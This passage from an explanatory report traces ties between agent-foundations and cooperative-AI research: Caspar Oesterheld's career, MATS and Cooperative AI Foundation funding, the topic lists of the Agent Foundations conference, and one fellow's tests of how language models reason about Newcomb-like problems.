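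Caspar Oesterheld's career has connected him to nearly every institution in this account. He wrote about cooperation with distant copies while at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was assistant director of Conitzer's lab. While there, he wrote the theory of bounded inductive rationality with Conitzer and Demski, who was still at MIRI. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld* says that he now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on improving how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check. It lists agent foundations among his interests but not cooperative AI, although he has published on both.

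MATS, the training programme where Demski is a mentor, has also taken scholars in cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent $34,147 on two of them in 2024 and 2025, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025).

Carnegie Mellon also has links to both fields, as it is home to Conitzer's lab and hosted the Agent Foundations conference in 2025 and 2026. This overlap may be partly a coincidence, because Iliad runs the conference and its announcement doesn't mention the lab. The conference's 2025 call listed 17 possible topics, including "game theory and multi-agent systems" and "coordination problems and acausal trade" (cooperation between agents that can't communicate or affect each other). For 2026, Iliad listed only six topics, and none of them mentions a second agent.

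This could mean that the organisers now leave such problems to cooperative AI, but the evidence is weak. The 2026 headings are much broader, and a talk on programs that read each other's code would fit under decision theory. The list also drops embedded agency and reflective stability, which nobody would assign to another field. The organisers might have just wanted a shorter list.

Money for cooperative AI also funds work on questions from agent foundations. Matīss Apinis, one of the foundation's 2026 doctoral fellows, tests how language models handle Newcomb-like problems and how they reason about which copy of themselves they might be. Philosophers have argued about both subjects for decades, mostly with a single imaginary agent in mind. Apinis wants to know whether AI systems would cooperate safely without communicating, and he says that hardly anyone has measured this in current models.
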